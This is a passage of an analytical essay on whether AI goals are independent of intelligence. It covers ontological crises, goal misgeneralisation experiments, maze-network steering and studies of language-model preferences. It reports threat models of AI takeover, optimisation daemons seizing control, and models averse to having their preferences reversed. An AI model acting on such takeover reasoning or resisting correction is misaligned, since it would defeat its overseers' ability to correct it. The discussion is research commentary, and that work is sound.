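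The Tuesday man's goal does not obviously harm him even that much. He would take his hand off a hot stove on a Tuesday, because the burn would still hurt on Wednesday. If agony would stop him from working, he would consider how the lost work would set back his plans for the rest of the week. He needs to know what day it is, so a swindler could harm him by lying about the date, but false information can harm any agent.

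Parfit's comparison between caring and believing could connect irrational goals with lost ability. He says in the Cogito interview that if there were no reasons for caring about things, there would be none for believing things either, and we might as well give up science. If minds use the same faculty to recognise both kinds of reason, a machine that was blind to reasons for caring might also be worse at weighing evidence. But Parfit's argument is about whether such reasons exist, and both kinds can exist without a mind needing the same faculty to respond to them. The Tuesday man, as Parfit describes him, has a defect in only one of his concerns.

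Arbital offers some evidence against any such disadvantage. By early 2017, researchers had described idealised agents that can reason about themselves, rewrite themselves and keep their goals, and whose designers can choose any utility function. Someone who thinks that every AI must come to value all sapient life would have to say that these designs can be made practical for that goal but not for making paperclips. However, the designs are extremely slow, because their computing time grows roughly doubly exponentially with the size of the propositions they consider. If propositions of size n took exactly 2^(2^n) steps, size 5 would take about 4 billion steps and size 6 about 18 billion billion. The shortcuts needed to make these designs practical might suit some goals better than others.

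Chalmers raises a related doubt. He thinks a design that keeps goals independent of reasoning is certainly possible, at least in limited systems, but may not be an effective route to AI. If the effective routes make a system learn its goals and its knowledge together, some goals might be hard to combine with great ability. Researchers can look for this difficulty by training models to hold strange goals and measuring what else changes, without first deciding whether those goals are irrational.

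## Can a fixed goal survive new knowledge? The diamond maximiser that learns physics

An agent can become unsure what its goal means without questioning whether the goal is worth having. Goals refer to things in the world, and as an agent learns more, it may find that those things are not what it thought they were.

Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* describes an AI whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. The entry uses diamond because, unlike human happiness, it seems easy to define as carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. But nobody knows how to write a program that would reliably pursue this goal, even with unlimited computing power.

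*Ontology identification* explains one reason. Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not what is inside them. In their AI's model of the world, carbon is a basic kind of object, labelled type 6, and each atom comes with a list of the atoms it bonds to. The utility function counts type-6 objects whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 objects. Then the AI learns nuclear physics. Its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons, but no type-6 objects. If it applies its utility function literally, it finds no diamond in any possible future, so it has no reason to prefer one plan to another.

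An agent's ontology is the set of basic concepts it uses to describe the world. An ontological shift is a change in those concepts, and it can leave an old goal without a clear meaning. Some writers call this problem an ontological crisis.

A person would probably say that a carbon atom was "really" a nucleus with six protons all along and carry on making diamonds, but this involves a choice. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. The old goal does not settle whether a crystal of carbon-14 is diamond, because the old ontology could not express the question. Arbital's definition allows any number of neutrons, but whoever wrote it already knew about neutrons.

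Time causes similar trouble. Suppose the AI scores a point for every year a carbon atom spends in a diamond. "A year" needs no explanation until the AI learns from relativity that a diamond flying at 87 per cent of the speed of light ages about half as fast as one on Earth. If the diamond flies for 100 years by Earth's clocks, each atom could score 100 points or about 50. Arbital's definition implies the lower score, because it uses the time that passes for the atom.

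Refusing to change the ontology would not help. *Ontology identification* describes a version of AIXI, the idealised reward maximiser, that wants diamonds and can consider only universes made of classical atoms. If it saw the results of quantum experiments, it would conclude that a gigantic computer, built from classical atoms, was simulating quantum physics and controlling its camera. It would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside that computer, and it is unclear what this would lead it to do in ours.

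Carbon at least corresponds to something in the new physics, but some goals refer to things that may not exist. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2014) imagines an AI that tries to get as many human souls as possible into heaven. It begins by encouraging compassion and churchgoing, then learns enough about human consciousness to conclude that there are no souls. Tegmark suspects that a goal such as maximising the meaningfulness of human life could fail in the same way.

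### Translating a goal into a new model

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, proposed a way to translate goals automatically. The agent has an old model of the world, which its utility function refers to, and a new one, which it now thinks more accurate. De Blanc looks for a map φ from the states of the new model to those of the old one. The agent then values a new state according to the old states it corresponds to:

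U_new(n) = Σₖ φ(k | n) × U_old(k)

Here n is a state in the new model, k is a state in the old one, and φ(k | n) is the share of n that the map assigns to k. The shares for each n add up to 1.

A good map should let either model stand in for the other. The agent takes a state in the new model, translates it into the old one, uses the old model to predict what an action will do, and translates the prediction back with a second map, φ⁻¹. The result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the opposite direction, and the two models should also predict similar observations. De Blanc searches for the pair of maps that makes the total mismatch as small as possible. His printed formula has a slip in the terms for observations. Corrected to fit his description, the mismatch is:

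Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

The subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and new models. Tˣ is a table giving the probability that action x will take the agent from each state to each other state, and A gives the probability of each observation in each state. D(P ‖ Q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which sums P × log(P/Q) over all the possibilities. It measures how badly the probabilities Q approximate the probabilities P, and is zero when they match.

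De Blanc tested the method on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor four squares long. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The best map he found matches each end to the same end of the old corridor, matches the square next to each end to its old counterpart, and splits the new middle square almost evenly between the two old middle squares. The right end is still worth 1 and every other square 0, as most people would expect.

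The result is less obvious if the agent's goal was to stand in the second square from the left:

| New square | Old square it matches | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was the second square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (share 0.503) and 3 (share 0.496) | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The middle square is now worth 0.503, about half as much as square 2. It has this value because the agent's old goal never settled how much the square was worth, not because the agent is unsure where it is. The agent would leave the middle square for a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of reaching square 2 and a 40 per cent chance of reaching square 4, because 0.6 is more than 0.503. If the middle square counted fully as "the second square", the agent would stay.

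Even the original goal was ambiguous, because the right end was also the fourth square from the left. De Blanc mentions, as a less plausible answer, that the agent might now stand one step short of the end. That would be correct if its owner had wanted it beside a charging point three steps from the left wall. Under the method, the agent goes to the end because the new right end looks the same to it as the old one, and the calculation doesn't include the owner's reasons.

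De Blanc called the method ad hoc and did not claim that it solved the problem. It works only for finite-state models and becomes impractical for large ones. His search also found several maps that no small adjustment could improve, and he reported the best from ten runs.

### Taylor's obliqueness thesis

Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks ontological shifts count against the strong form of the orthogonality thesis. She also rejects the opposite view, which she calls "diagonal", that the final goals of all agents would converge to a single point as intelligence increased. She thinks greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without leading every agent to the same ones. Under her alternative, the obliqueness thesis, agents do not divide neatly into beliefs that improve with thought and values that stay fixed.

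One of Taylor's arguments is that real agents lack the computing power to compare every plan by its expected utility in a complex world, so a weak agent will usually have inconsistent preferences. A more capable agent will remove many of these inconsistencies, partly because others could exploit them, as the trader exploited the man whose preferences changed every Tuesday. Weak agents may also lack the concepts that some values need. She points out that an animal whose brain is too simple for social life is unlikely to have the values of a social animal.

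This links values to intelligence, but consistency restricts the form of an agent's preferences much more than their content. A paperclip maximiser can be perfectly consistent. Bostrom had already accepted that a very simple mind might be unable to hold a very complex goal.

Taylor uses logical induction to argue that the content changes too. Logical induction is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before they are proved or disproved, using a simulated market in which programs bet on them. The market can settle on almost any probability for statements that can be neither proved nor disproved, so, like values, these don't converge on one answer. But such statements are hard to identify in advance, and their probabilities still move as the market makes them consistent with other beliefs. Taylor suggests that if a symbol in the system stood for utility, its interpretation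 would drift in the same way. This is plausible for an agent that must work out what it values. A designer could instead keep a fixed rule for counting diamonds outside the market, although an ontological shift could still make that rule useless.

Another argument is that probability and utility are interchangeable. An agent that ranks plans by expected utility multiplies probabilities by utilities, and only the products affect the ranking. We can therefore double the weight of some possible states of the world, halve the utility of everything that happens in them, and leave the ranking of plans unchanged.

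Suppose that exactly one of two hills contains diamonds, and the diamond maximiser can dig on only one. It gives each hill an even chance. The north hill would yield 60 tonnes if it has the diamonds, and the south hill 80. Digging north is therefore worth 0.5 × 60 = 30 and digging south 0.5 × 80 = 40, so it digs south. A second agent thinks the diamonds are twice as likely to be in the north hill as in the south, but values each tonne half as much if they are in the north. For this agent, digging north is worth 2/3 × 30 = 20 and digging south 1/3 × 80 ≈ 26.7, so it also digs south. New evidence about the hills would not make the agents choose differently from each other, because it would change both agents' odds by the same factor.

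So different combinations of beliefs and values can explain the same behaviour. The atom-bound version of AIXI is an extreme case, since giving no probability to universes where carbon atoms aren't fundamental has the same effect as not caring what happens in them. Taylor argues that an agent's beliefs are unlikely to be independent of its intelligence, so its values are unlikely to be independent of it either. She adds that the argument from paying aliens also depends on exchanging values for beliefs, because it replaces a strange desire for paperclips with a strange belief about how to get rich.

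The mathematics is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Intelligence helps an agent correct beliefs that evidence can test, but it doesn't determine the agent's starting probabilities for things it can never test. Values may resemble those starting probabilities. Taylor herself considers this argument weaker than the one from limited computing power. In any case, an agent that always acts like a paperclip maximiser is just as dangerous whether we attribute its behaviour to its beliefs or its desires.

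Her argument from ontological shifts is more persuasive. In the easiest case, a new ontology agrees with the old one and only adds detail, as a better street map might add house numbers. An old goal would then carry over unchanged. But changes in physics have often discarded old concepts. Relativity, for example, has no equivalent of Newton's absolute time. Taylor compares the problem to matching a plan of a house with the real house, which turns out to have more rooms, connected in different ways. The old concepts have to warp to fit. An agent could measure the warping and choose the translation with the least, much as de Blanc does, but Taylor regards the choice of measure as more like a preference than a requirement of rationality. If more intelligent agents use different ontologies, and translation changes their goals, then their goals will depend on their intelligence.

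It is less clear that this refutes the strong form. Suppose the aliens pay for diamonds. The paid workers would also learn nuclear physics and have to ask whether carbon-14 counted, so an agent that wanted diamonds for their own sake would face no extra question. If the aliens paid for souls in heaven and there were no souls, nobody could earn the money, so the strong form would not cover that goal. The one real difference is that the workers could ask the aliens what they meant, whereas an agent with diamonds as its final goal may have nobody to ask.

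Taylor's rough guess is that intelligence and values are 3 degrees apart, which would make them almost diagonal, though she says she isn't sure what question she is answering. A commenter guessed 60 degrees, and nobody has proposed a way to measure the angle.

### Would goals converge on intelligence itself?

The philosopher Nick Land takes something close to the diagonal view. In a passage that *Of Machines and Monkeys* quotes, he attacks the claim "that values are transcendent in relation to intelligence", meaning that they come from outside it. Land thinks that supposedly instrumental drives, such as self-preservation, are the only final goals that matter, and that the most important is the drive to become more intelligent. According to Taylor's *Book Review: Xenosystems*, he regards refusing to reflect on one's values as intentional stupidity, which is likely to lose in a fight.

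Land also changes the story of Gandhi's pill so that the pill would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent, but might alter his values in ways he couldn't foresee without taking it. Land thinks that refusing this pill means placing some fixed value above thought.

A paperclip maximiser could decide whether to take the pill by comparing how many paperclips it would expect to make with and without it. Suppose the pill has a 5 per cent chance of leaving its goal intact and multiplying its output by 100, and that otherwise it would make no paperclips. It would expect to make five times as many paperclips with the pill, so it would take it despite a 95 per cent chance of losing its goal. So an agent that cares only about its present goal might still risk losing that goal. But it would prefer a safer way of gaining the same ability, and the example doesn't imply that its new goal would be intelligence.

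*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* turns Land's view into a claim about competition. To go on wanting paperclips, an agent must keep translating between its latest physics and a rough human concept of bent wire. This takes effort, so when competition is fierce, the agent may lose to rivals that value intelligence and power directly. The essay predicts that the winners will care about intelligence but not about paperclips or human morality.

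Translating its goal might take very little effort for a machine that could run a civilisation. An agent that valued intelligence for its own sake would need to translate too, because new knowledge could change what counts as "intelligence" or "capability". A commenter on the essay adds that competition need not favour intelligence. Ants are very successful, and huge numbers of simple AIs that copied themselves quickly might defeat a few brilliant ones. The essay's author replies that ants don't compete with humans to control the future, and that humans could change the ants' environment faster than they could adapt.

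The essay also concedes that an agent with a crude goal might defeat its rivals before competition could affect that goal. It argues that such an agent would still need great intelligence to stay in control. This is true, but the agent could value that intelligence purely as a means of making paperclips.

The writer William Gillis (2016) reaches a more limited conclusion in *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises*. He thinks humans survive big changes in their view of the world because the human mind is not a single agent with a single utility function. A person thinks about a new discovery in different moods, on different days, and from the imagined viewpoints of other people. Some of these ways of thinking cope with the discovery better than others, and as they influence each other, the person's values change. If this is the only way to survive such changes, a mind capable of pioneering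 science must be open to changes in its values. An AI that kept paperclips as its fixed goal would then be unable to do the science it needed to take over the world, and people could notice and destroy it.

Gillis admits this is "cold comfort". An AI that took over would first have drifted away from paperclips, possibly to another goal just as alien. His argument also requires that there is no other way to survive an ontological shift, but humans may use one.

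### How an agent could keep its goal

In *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, LessWrong writer Wei Dai imagines a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house and models the world as everyday objects. A prankster upgrades that model to particle physics. The robot's utility function takes a list of objects as input, so it crashes when it receives particles instead.

People who learn physics don't crash, and Dai thinks this is because they keep their old concepts of themselves, other people and mere things, and use the new physics only when it helps with a prediction. A physicist can study particles all day and still love her children without deciding which particles make up a child. If so, humans' ability to cope with new physics is not good evidence for Gillis's claim that coping requires a change of values.

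An AI might do the same, using new physics to make predictions and its old concepts to judge the results. *Ontology identification* predicts that a practical AI will use a model with several levels, thinking about wings when it designs aircraft and atoms when it does chemistry. But nobody has worked out how to reason about probabilities with such a model. The entry also predicts that an AI will run into trouble long before it discovers new physics, when it finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

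Dai doubts that the human method will work for ever. It relies on a clear idea of what a person is, so it may fail if people can copy themselves many times or merge into group minds. He hopes there is a general method for moving from any ontology to another, which might solve several ethical problems at once, but he takes seriously the possibility that no satisfactory method exists. A commenter thinks it more likely that too many translations would fit than that none would. The corridor example supports this, since the middle square could reasonably have been worth 0, 1 or anything in between.

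Defenders of the orthogonality thesis can reply that an agent can use its present goal to choose how to translate that goal into a new model of the world. The agent's usual reason for protecting its goal is also a reason to prepare before its model changes. It could keep some sample diamonds and arrange to value whatever turns out to have the same structure. *Ontology identification* suggests two similar methods: searching the new model for things that bond to four similar things, and searching for the causes of pictures of diamonds.

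Preparation matters because, once the old concept has lost its meaning, the agent can't work out which translation would produce the most diamond without first deciding what diamond is. It could ask its programmers, but if its definition of a programmer also refers to basic carbon atoms, it may be unable to recognise them.

These methods work better for ordinary diamonds than for borderline cases, which can matter a great deal when the agent is a maximiser. If some doubtful material counts fully as diamond and takes slightly fewer resources to make than ordinary diamond, the agent will make almost nothing else.

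Shared concepts could make translation easier. The idea of natural abstractions is that different minds studying the same world will tend to form many of the same useful concepts. *Ontology identification* describes the hope that a suitable AI would form a natural category for diamond, which a program could find again after each shift. This seems reasonable for diamonds, since any engineer has a use for the concept of a very hard form of carbon, but it is less certain for values. A commenter on *Beliefs Are Chosen to Serve Goals*, discussing whether values converge, doubts that natural abstractions capture value well.

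Taylor also worries that subsystems could have goals of their own. A designer might give an AI a fixed goal and let it search through vast numbers of programs for good predictors. One of those programs could be an intelligent agent that predicts well in order to gain influence, then takes control. Taylor calls such subsystems optimisation daemons, and thinks they tend to appear when designers separate beliefs from values in a simple way.

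A commenter replied that an intelligent agent could build something like an immune system against daemons. It would leave itself open to a takeover only if it expected the winner to have values close to its own. The commenter was confident of this but didn't describe such a defence. If a daemon did take over, the system would lose its original goal, and the new one need not be any better for humans.

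### Which way would the goal move?

LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* says an AI that went through an ontological shift might lose all ability to understand the world and so pose no threat. It also warns that an AI that re-evaluated its preferences might become very unfriendly, and that people might not notice the change until something went wrong.

A goal of protecting people may be at greater risk than a goal of making diamonds. We usually think of persons as whole human minds. An AI might describe minds by their brain regions and particular abilities, and would then have to decide which combinations counted as persons. *Ontology identification* compares this with the human question of how much to care about chimpanzees, which have brains built much like ours but smaller frontal cortexes and no complex language. Deciding what counts as a person is the same kind of problem as deciding whether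 carbon-14 counts as carbon, but a wrong answer could leave some people unprotected.

Tegmark argues that only goals stated purely in physical terms, such as maximising entropy or the computing capacity of the universe, are sure to remain well defined as an AI learns more. He knows of none that is also desirable, and he warns that a superintelligence could pursue such a goal more effectively by eliminating us. One goal on his list is to maximise the share of matter that takes the form of a particular organism. If that organism were human, the goal would keep us in existence, but perhaps in terrible conditions.

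Tegmark also suggests that an AI that understood itself might treat its programmed goal as people who use contraception treat the evolutionary "goal" of passing on genes. But people never had that goal, only desires that used to serve it, such as the desire for sex, which contraception lets them satisfy without having children. The comparison is better evidence that a system can acquire a rough substitute for its designers' intended goal than that it will abandon a goal it really has.

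Some invented numbers show why the direction matters. Suppose that an AI has a 50 per cent chance of starting with a goal that is safe for humans. Each ontological shift has a 10 per cent chance of making a safe goal unsafe and a 1 per cent chance of making an unsafe goal safe. If g is the chance that the goal is safe before a shift, the chance afterwards is

0.9 × g + 0.01 × (1 − g)

After five shifts, the chance of a safe goal falls from 50 per cent to about 32. If the 10 per cent and 1 per cent were swapped, it would rise to about 68. Someone who expects new knowledge to make AI safer needs a reason to prefer the second set of numbers, and the difficulty of translating old concepts into new ones is not such a reason.

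## Do trained networks have a separate goal component? A maze-solver and language models

In many of the arguments so far, the agent keeps its goal separate from its knowledge. A satellite navigation system, for example, stores the destination separately from its map and its method for finding routes. If the driver replaces "hospital" with "casino", the system finds the way just as well. Similarly, in the formula for expected utility, programmers can change U, the goal, without changing P, the system's estimate of what each action will lead to.

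*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans with two learned parts, one that predicts the results of actions and one that scores them. If the scores contain a systematic error, better predictions can make the system more dangerous, because it then plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

Many trained networks have no such entry in their design. They compute an action directly from what they observe:

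a = f(observation; θ)

Here θ stands for all the network's parameters, which may number in the billions. Training adjusts them together, and nothing marks some as knowledge and others as goals. The result may resemble a commuter who has driven the same route for years without seeing a map. He gets to work reliably, but nobody can send him somewhere else by changing one word. Training might still produce something like a destination entry without anyone designing it, and researchers have looked for one.

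### Goals without a part to hold them

Belrose and Pope, who criticise the counting argument, think that to say a system has a goal is to describe a pattern in its behaviour, much as we might say that a thermostat "wants" the room to be at 20 degrees. They think it is a mistake to look for the goal as a separate part of the system. If they are right, there is no such part for training to fill, so it makes no sense to ask which of many possible goals training will put there.

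Shard theory, which Quintin Pope developed with Alexander Turner, suggests that a network might have many separate tendencies, or "shards", instead of a separate goal component. On this theory, rewards for behaviour in particular situations produce the shards, and each shard becomes active in situations like those that produced it. Similarly, someone may take a biscuit whenever the tin is open in front of them, yet leave biscuits off next week's shopping list. These two tendencies need not come from a single ranking of outcomes.

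Defenders of orthogonality reply that the thesis is about which agents are possible and doesn't require a separate goal component. Bostrom and Armstrong both allowed for agents without one.

This reply is enough to defend the logical form of the thesis, but not the strong form. If a goal is spread through the same parts of a network that make it capable, some goals might fit those parts better than others.

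### Agents that kept their skill and pursued the wrong target

It is possible to define a goal by behaviour alone and still separate it from skill. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compare two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes through an environment. The first supposes that the agent is pursuing some reward function R, and averages over the candidates:

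p_agent(τ) = Σ_R P(τ | R) × P(R)

The second explanation treats the agent as a device with no goal, and averages over possible devices in the same way. If the agent earns little reward in a new environment, but the first explanation still makes its paths more probable than the second does, then the agent has kept its skill but is pursuing the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation.

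One example is the coin-collecting agent that ran to the end of the level and ignored the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with the same result, and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them elsewhere in the level.

In another game, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which required a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers instead provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys brought it no reward. A third agent had learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it usually went to the gem.

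These agents could still find their way around, so their skill did not depend on having the target their designers intended. That supports the idea that skill and goals can vary independently, but it doesn't show that the agents had a separate part for the goal. In the coin game, the agent had an "actor", which chose its moves, and a "critic", which estimated how much reward lay ahead. The two had learned different substitutes for the coin, so even this simple agent had no single, clear goal.

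### Moving the target inside a maze-solver

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the inside of a network that Langosco's team had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the cheese was later placed elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes to the top-right corner.

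The researchers studied about 5,000 mazes in which the network had to choose between the two at a fork. Always guessing "cheese" would have predicted the network's choice correctly 71.4 per cent of the time. A simple statistical model that used three distances, including the distance from the fork to the cheese, was right 82.4 per cent of the time. The network was more likely to choose the cheese when the cheese was close in a straight line, even after the researchers allowed for the number of steps needed to reach it. This fits shard theory, since the network seems to have had at least two tendencies whose strength depended on the situation. Turner co-wrote the paper.

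About halfway through its calculation, the network produces 128 grids of numbers, called channels, with 32,768 numbers in all. Eleven of these channels tracked the position of the cheese. To check that the network used them, the researchers replaced their contents with those from a different maze. This changed the network's most likely move at the fork in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, compared with 11 per cent when it was in the same place.

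The researchers then set a single number in one channel to 5.5. The network often went to the part of the maze corresponding to that number and ignored the real cheese. It needed no new training and could still solve mazes, so this is the clearest sign of something like a destination entry in a trained network.

The researchers could not steer the network to every location, and squares far from its usual path to the top-right corner were hard to reach. They scored their edits by the network's average chance of taking each correct step on the direct route to a target. In small mazes, editing one channel gave a score of 0.647 and editing all 11 gave 0.695. Placing real cheese on the target worked better than either edit, so the network must have had other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers had not found.

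It is also unclear whether the edit changed a goal. The channels carry information about where the cheese is, which is more like a belief than a desire. A man who is convinced that his keys are in the garden will go there, but he still wants his keys. Similarly, the edited network may still have been seeking cheese, but with wrong information about where it was. To change the goal itself, the researchers would have had to make the network seek something else without changing its information about the maze. The experiment therefore shows that one input to the network's choices is separable, but not that its goal is.

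### Do language models have a consistent ranking of outcomes?

A maze-solver has very few things it could want. Language models can express preferences about almost anything, so researchers can test whether those preferences fit together. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and made them choose. The outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers presented each pair in both orders, then fitted a utility to every outcome:

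P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility and σ measures how much that utility varies from one choice to the next. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the difference into a probability. If two outcomes have equal average utility, the formula predicts the model will choose each half the time. The further x's average utility is above the other outcome's, the closer the probability of choosing x gets to 1.

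Larger models fitted this formula better. They also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A model choosing at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, because two of the eight possible patterns of choices are cycles. In the largest models, the rate was below 1 per cent.

The utilities also predicted some behaviour outside the forced choices. When asked an open-ended question, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time. The researchers could also estimate an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity, and this worked better in larger models.

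These results are what we would expect if models had something like a utility function, but they don't show that it is a separate part of the network. A formula can summarise a network's choices even if the network doesn't use that formula to make them. The estimates from internal activity are better evidence, though information can be present in a network without controlling what it does.

As models became more capable, their preferences became more alike. This bears on the practical form of the thesis, because it means a model's capability was some evidence of its values. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the cause is overlapping training data, in which case intelligence may have contributed little. Some of the shared values were also bad. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models were also more averse to futures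 in which their strongest preferences had been reversed, as goal-content integrity would predict, but the researchers did not find that the models actively resisted such changes.

### A harder test of consistency

Someone who prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. In *Incoherent Values*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) used this principle to test whether models' preferences extend to new cases. They took outcomes from the earlier study and had an AI model write better and worse versions of each to make a seven-step "ladder". After checking the ladders, they kept 100 and compared every step with 30 other statements. A model with consistent values should never become less likely to choose the steps as they improve.

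Across 16 model configurations, the order held all the way up in only 59.5 per cent of cases on average. The results for three sizes of GPT-5.4 show that larger models were not always more consistent, and that letting a model reason before it answered made a big difference:

| GPT-5.4 version | Order held without reasoning | Order held with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
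| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent models' values are. But the test is strict, because a single dip anywhere on a ladder counts as a failure. If each of the six moves up the ladder independently had a 92 per cent chance of keeping the order, the whole ladder would pass only 0.92⁶ ≈ 61 per cent of the time. The average score is therefore compatible with models that usually respond correctly to an improvement. When asked to compare two steps of the same ladder directly, models chose the better one 97.3 per cent of the time.

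Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders and then got the highest score on them, so the ladders may suit its way of ranking outcomes better than other models'.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because a model can rank a fixed list almost without cycles and still make mistakes when an item changes slightly. The differences between topics may be better evidence of how models store their values. With reasoning, the order held in 89 per cent of cases about life and species, but only 39 per cent of cases about personal freedom. This could mean that models learn their values topic by topic rather than applying one general ranking. But the first figure is based on four ladders and the second on three, and the steps on some ladders may be harder to tell apart.

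### Are different values tangled together?

People can recognise that a sentence is grammatical even if it describes something terrible. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether language models also distinguish moral goodness from other kinds, such as grammatical correctness. They wrote 17 sentences about actions that ranged from very immoral to very moral, and made four versions of each with different numbers of grammatical errors. In another set, they left the grammar unchanged and added an irrelevant object, such as a cheap or expensive watch on a nurse's wrist.

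Human ratings of morality and grammar were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, the correlation was 0.46. Rating grammar from −10 to 10, the model gave −3.77 to a correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop and 9.29 to one about spending retirement savings on clean water for villages. Its ratings of economic value were even more distorted, with a correlation of 0.73 to its moral ratings. The influence went only one way, since neither bad grammar nor a cheap watch made an action seem less moral.

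The researchers then found a direction in the network's internal activity that distinguished good deeds from bad ones, and reversed the activity along it. The model's moral ratings became less accurate, but its ratings of economic value became more accurate, and their correlation with real prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. Its grammar ratings also improved when the researchers intervened in the middle layers.

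This is evidence of tangling, since the model's moral judgements affected judgements that should not depend on morality. It is also evidence that researchers can partly undo the tangling. It doesn't support Railton's suggestion that removing a machine's ethical sensitivity might damage the rest of its intelligence, because two other abilities improved. But rating sentences is a narrow task, and a model's ratings may not reflect what it would try to achieve.

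The tangling did not depend on the number of parameters, and it did not appear in the largest closed models' ratings. Cho and colleagues suspect it begins with the many uses of words like "good" in the training text. They also suggest that such overlaps could explain why fine-tuning a model on one kind of bad behaviour can produce others. Some researchers trace this effect to features for whole personas.

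### Can researchers find the parts that hold a value?

In *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs*, Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for values in attention heads, the components of a language model that carry information between positions in a text. They trained a simple classifier on each head's activity to distinguish, for example, truthful answers from false ones. In Qwen3-8B, fewer than 3 per cent of heads gave classifiers that were more than 80 per cent accurate for honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness or coherence.

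They then almost silenced the 15 per cent of heads that were most informative about a given quality, and compared the effect with silencing the same number of random heads. Another language model judged the answers:

| Model and quality | Good answers, no change | Random heads silenced | Selected heads silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, honesty | 61% | 41% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, helpfulness | 85% | 77% | 34% |
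| Qwen3-8B, honesty | 68% | 57% | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, harmlessness (one of two tests) | 59% | 24% | 34% |

In most cases, silencing the selected heads did much more damage than silencing random ones, but the models processed ordinary text equally well either way. Strengthening the selected heads' activity could also improve a quality. For example, it raised Yi-1.5-9B's share of honest answers from 62 to 69 per cent. These results suggest that values are at least partly separable from general language ability.

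However, the harmlessness results were mixed, and in one case silencing random heads did more damage than silencing the selected ones. The heads for honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness also overlapped, so silencing one group affected the other qualities. These qualities also involve ability as well as values. The honesty test, for example, asks questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions, so a model needs both knowledge and a tendency to tell the truth to pass it. Silencing the relevant heads may have made the models less able rather than less honest. Ma and colleagues say that they have not fully established what causes what.

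### Are larger models' errors systematic or random?

If a model had a fixed but wrong goal, its errors should tend in the same direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by giving models the same task many times and dividing their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of the error, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. The researchers define incoherence as variance divided by total error. Suppose an archer's arrows land 3 centimetres to the left of the target on average, with a variance of 16. Her total error is the squared bias plus the variance, 9 + 16 = 25, so her incoherence is 16/25, or 64 per cent. If practice reduces the average miss to 1 centimetre and the variance to 4, her error falls to 5 but her incoherence rises to 80 per cent. A model can likewise become more incoherent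 even as its bias and variance both fall.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became, even when the researchers compared attempts at the same task. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions but tended to be more incoherent on the hardest ones, although that trend was noisy.

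In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned what to aim for faster than they learned to pursue it reliably. In this simple case, learning the target was at least partly separate from learning the skill.

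Hägele and colleagues expect that advanced AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, and will be less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. But random errors do not show that a system lacks a goal. A chess player who blunders unpredictably still wants to win. The tasks also had clear correct answers, and the researchers did not think the models' training had rewarded the wrong thing. They warn that if it had, the resulting bias could become the main source of error as other errors disappeared. Their results are therefore weak evidence about a highly capable model trained on a faulty reward.

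### What tangled goals would mean for the strong form

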